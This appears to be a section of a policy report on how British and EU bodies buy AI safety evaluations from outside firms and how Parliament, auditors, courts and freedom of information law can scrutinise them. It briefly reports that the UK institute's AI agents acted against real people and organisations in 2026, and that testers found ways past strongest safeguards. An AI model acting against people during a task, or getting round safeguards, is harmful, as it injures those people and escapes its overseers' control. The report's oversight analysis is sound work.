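The case for relying on outside firms is that a small permanent staff soon falls behind. At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so an official who left a developer two years ago would never have helped build models as capable as today's. Staff at outside firms can keep up better by testing models for several developers. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies' resources as inflexible and expect competition between private firms to produce better methods for standardised tests.

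The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. It overlooks government testing in Britain and the United States when it argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by developers or by firms that developers choose. A clearinghouse could give governments access to more evaluators, but whoever accredits them would need much of the expertise of an intelligent customer.

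The British evidence suggests that public staff can keep up in at least some subjects. The UK institute, AISI, has found ways past the strongest safeguards and measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking. Recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Staff who had lost touch with the field would have struggled to detect that change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" and see its dependence on developers' goodwill as the main threat to its work.

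But the institute has kept up with outside help, working with Irregular and hiring Rethink Priorities for cyber security. Most of the evidence is also about hacking, where a tester can see whether an attack worked. Progress in biology is harder to measure, and the institute has paid others to do more of that work. There is less evidence about CAISI, because it publishes little of its work.

Hiring outside firms doesn't automatically keep a government current either. The EU's purchase took nine months, long enough for a test to become too easy. Firms may also keep what they learn to themselves. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' climate research and the auditors in the Enron scandal as cases where private organisations withheld inside knowledge. They want governments to have the right to see auditors' information as well as developers'.

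Governments can also keep their own staff's expertise current. The IAEA recommends continuing training, placements at other regulators and succession planning. Fixed-term hiring brings in people with recent experience, but they leave when their contracts end. If an institute loses its test designers every few years, their successors may not know why it rejected a method.

The IAEA expects a new regulator to rely heavily on outside support at first, then less as its staff gain experience. The UK institute's safeguards testing has developed this way. The AI Office's contractors are due to finish their work at about the end of 2028, so it has until then to build similar expertise.

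## How legislators, auditors and the public can check a bought evaluation

An institute with enough experts can check its contractors, but it also needs outside scrutiny. In Britain that job falls mainly to Parliament, the National Audit Office, the courts and the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law. They can find out who tested an AI model, what the government paid, and whether officials examined the work before relying on it, though they are not equipped to test the model themselves.

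### Who answers for a finding

Suppose a contractor tests an unreleased model for the UK institute and reports that the model gives hackers little help. The contractor answers to the institute under their contract. The institute is part of government, so a minister answers to Parliament for its advice, whoever ran the test. The department's most senior official answers separately to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for how the money was spent. An MP who doubts the finding has to ask the minister, who asks the institute, which may have to ask the contractor.

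This chain worked fairly well after the institute's AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. He also conceded that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had detected the incident itself, so he did not have to rely on a supplier's account.

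When a contractor runs the evaluation, its findings can change before they reach ministers. The contractor might report a low score and add that it ran out of processing budget. If the institute passes on only the score, the minister may tell Parliament that the model poses little risk, without anyone having lied. Direct contact with ministers reduces this danger. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day.

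Accountability can also fail between the minister and Parliament. An MP who asked about Faculty's November 2024 contract, for example, got details that matched none of the institute's known contracts with the firm. Getting a better answer may be harder because the government has since moved science to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and based its AI minister in the Cabinet Office.

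Developers are outside the chain of accountability. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. It lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British law.

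### Agreements that limit publication

An evaluator usually gets access to a developer's internal systems through an agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these agreements settle access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. The British government does not appear to have published the terms on which developers let the institute test unreleased models. If those terms let a developer object to publication, a minister could have a worrying result but be unable to show it to Parliament.

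MPs have already been unable to see a private evaluation in full. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

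Byrne's response of the same title (2026) went out the same day, 4 December. He asked for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a reason for keeping material from the public does not justify keeping it from a committee. He has a good point, since Anthropic's stated worry was that the information would help competing developers. Sharing the report with MPs would still carry some risk of a leak, and the committee would need advisers who could understand the evidence.

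### What each body can demand

| Body | What it can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Commons select committee | Witnesses, papers and records | It has no practical way to punish a refusal, and cannot compel people abroad |
| National Audit Office | Documents about public spending, including some that contractors hold | It cannot question the merits of a policy or order a remedy |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | Witnesses and documents, with powers like those of a court | The law bars it from investigating government's commercial contracts |
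| Information Commissioner | The release of information that a public body holds | Exemptions apply, and the public body can appeal |
| Courts | Evidence in a case, and the cancellation of an unlawful decision | Someone with legal standing must sue, usually within weeks or months |

Committees get most of their evidence because witnesses want to avoid bad publicity. In 2019 the House of Commons formally admonished Dominic Cummings, of the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to appear before a committee, but imposed no other penalty. Most witnesses do attend. On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four developers, and finally the institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). That order let MPs put the former employees'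 claims to the companies.

The National Audit Office is better suited to examining contracts. Its staff could read the unredacted order forms, compare what suppliers promised with what they delivered, and ask who at the institute had checked the work. But they would need outside experts to judge the tests. The office does not appear to have published an examination of the institute's evaluation contracts.

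The ombudsman is of little use for checking a bought evaluation. A member of the public has to complain through an MP and claim to have suffered an injustice, and the ombudsman cannot investigate contracts. The European Ombudsman has a wider remit and can investigate complaints like the one about the consultancies and the EU's AI code, but her recommendations are not binding.

Courts can obtain internal documents that a department would not volunteer. In 2021 the campaign group Good Law Project persuaded the High Court that the Cabinet Office had shown apparent bias in giving a contract to Public First, a research firm whose owners were friends of Cummings. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2022, but the case still put officials' emails about the choice of supplier on the public record. A similar case could examine how a department chose an AI evaluator, but judges would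 be reluctant to decide whether the evaluator's test was any good.

Other jurisdictions have stronger powers in some respects. American congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and people who defy them risk prosecution. The European Court of Auditors can inspect the records of anyone paid from the EU budget, including the AI Office's contractors.

### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a British public body for information it holds. The body normally has 20 working days to reply. The Act does not cover private contractors directly, but it does cover information they hold on a department's behalf, such as the institute's test transcripts on a supplier's servers.

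Several exemptions could apply to a safety evaluation. Some require a public-interest test, under which the public body must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |
| 40 | Other people's personal data | Not in most cases |
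| 41 | Information that outsiders gave in confidence | No, but a similar question arises in deciding whether release would be unlawful |
| 24 | National security | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about the security services | No |

To withhold information under section 43 because of commercial harm, a department has to identify whose interests would suffer and show that release would harm them or be likely to harm them. It then has to apply the public-interest test. A department might be able to withhold a supplier's daily rates while the supplier is bidding for similar work, because competitors could use them to undercut it. The total price of a finished contract is harder to withhold, particularly if the department has published the prices of other contracts with the same firm.

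Derry City Council refused to release its airport agreement with the airline Ryanair. In 2006 the Information Tribunal ruled that the council could not simply guess at the harm to Ryanair, and that the public interest favoured disclosure. It also held that section 41, which exempts confidential information obtained from others, did not apply, because the council had negotiated the agreement with Ryanair rather than "obtained" it from the airline. By the same reasoning, a department would struggle to use section 41 to withhold the terms of an access agreement with an AI developer. It would have a better case for withholding technical documents that the developer had supplied.

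Under section 40, a department must withhold a person's data if releasing it would break data protection law, and the Act provides no further public-interest test. But data protection law often involves weighing the requester's legitimate interest against the person's rights, so departments tend to name senior officials and remove the names of junior staff. The exemption covers only living people who can be identified, so it did not fit some of the redactions in Faculty's December 2024 order form.

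Anyone who wants that form in full can ask the department to review its decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner for free. The commissioner can order disclosure, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. The process can take many months, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one tested. Delay matters less for contracts, because the names of a supplier and its other clients still help people judge its later work.

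Records of secret work with the National Cyber Security Centre would be much harder to obtain. The centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so section 23 covers information it supplies to the institute.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

In September 2026, MPs' questions helped end a conflict of interest within days. Matt Clifford had planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, while working for Anthropic. Officials learned of the plan on 31 July. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), in August they assessed the conflict and agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company.

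The public learned of the job on 2 September. In a House of Commons letter two days later, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked the AI minister what assessment the officials had made and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair was going to work for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA. Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. No one alleged improper conduct.

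Onwurah said that important questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald's reply on 18 September described the safeguards but did not include the assessment or answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal. Clifford was to stay until 6 November under stricter terms that ruled out new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest. The committee's letters were particularly valuable because Parliament had exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, although people can still request information from its parent department.

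The case shows that publicity can change the outcome of a department's judgement about one person, even when the facts have not changed. Officials had known about the job for a month and considered the conflict manageable. The case does not prove them wrong, since the safeguards had little time to succeed or fail.

Clifford's case is a poor guide to conflicts in firms, which cannot give up their clients as easily as he gave up one post. Neither Faculty nor DSIT announced any change after the Guardian's report in January 2025. A committee investigating a firm would need its client list, the names of the staff on each job and the buyer's conflict assessment. Those documents are much less likely to become public than a well-known person's new job.

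### The AEF-1 standard

Legislators also need a way to judge an evaluation once they have information about it. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations by Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues. The testing organisation Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions in four areas:

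- **Access.** Evaluators need at least to be able to put open-ended queries to the model. Ideally they can also examine its internals.
- **Resources.** They need enough time, and enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** They disclose their methods and any relevant conflicts of interest.

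The first condition would be hard for many evaluations to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that developers often updated their systems without letting evaluators retest them.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. A tester who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 forbids the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so.

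Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the discussions elsewhere in the same publication, so the example supports the criticism of the checklist more than it supports a charge of concealment.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes close staff and funding ties between the forum's members and the AI industry. The forum's members are evaluators writing rules for evaluators, so they may have been too lenient about the kinds of ties they have. Governments could adopt AEF-1's four conditions and write their own, stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

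The standard is hard to apply to bought evaluations because few published government studies name a contractor. One exception is the UK institute's 2026 study with Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which looked at how models' hacking scores rise with their token budgets. The study examined a testing method rather than the safety of one product, but the same four conditions are relevant.

The study is strongest on resources, because it measured the effect of allowing a model more processing. It probably also met the minimum for access, since the testers had to run models repeatedly to compare different amounts of processing. To interpret the scores, a reader would also need to know whether the models' safeguards were on, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

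Autonomy and transparency are harder to assess. There is no sign that a developer controlled the study, but Irregular has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would count as a potential conflict to disclose under AEF-1. The institute named its partner and published the main result, but it is unclear whether the institute paid for the work, or on what terms.

The case also exposes a gap in AEF-1 for government use. Its rule on control concerns the "system provider", meaning the developer, so a department that pressed a contractor to soften a politically awkward finding would not break it. Parliament would want to know whether the department or the developer had changed the report.

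### What to keep secret and what to publish

Governments have good reasons for keeping parts of an evaluation secret. Transcripts about dangerous viruses could help attackers, and testers would have to replace any questions that leaked. Publishing a working jailbreak would expose every user of the system until the developer fixed it.

Redacting trade secrets can be justified, because developers would be less willing to cooperate with the UK institute if it revealed their training methods to competitors. But a company can also claim commercial sensitivity to hide an embarrassing finding. An independent person who has seen the material, such as an auditor or a committee's adviser, could check whether a redaction protects a real secret.

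Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes such as the false references in Deloitte's Australian report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators clearly state an evaluation's purpose and the kind of user it represents. AISI describes the Canadian approach as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details and test data.

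For a bought evaluation, a government could publish the following at little risk:

- The names of contractors and subcontractors, so that outsiders can look up their other clients. A department could delay naming a small team if publicity would put its staff in danger.
- What each contractor did. A firm that wrote the questions had a different influence from one that graded the answers.
- Each firm's declaration of conflicts, and what the department did about them. This need not include the names of junior staff.
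- The price, the dates and the way the department chose the supplier.
- The version of the model, the type of access, and the time and processing allowed. If the model is unreleased, this can wait until its launch.
- Whether the developer or the department could edit the report, and whether either did.
- Disagreements between evaluators about the conclusion.
- The main limits of the test, in general terms. A detailed list of untested methods of attack could be useful to an attacker.

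The institute could publish test questions once it has stopped using them, provided they contain nothing dangerous. Outsiders could then check whether the questions were sensible, although too late to affect the original decision.

Disclosing most of this would take very little space. METR (2026) opened its summary of a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 with a three-sentence note on independence. In it, METR disclosed that it had worked without pay, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR had approved the final text.
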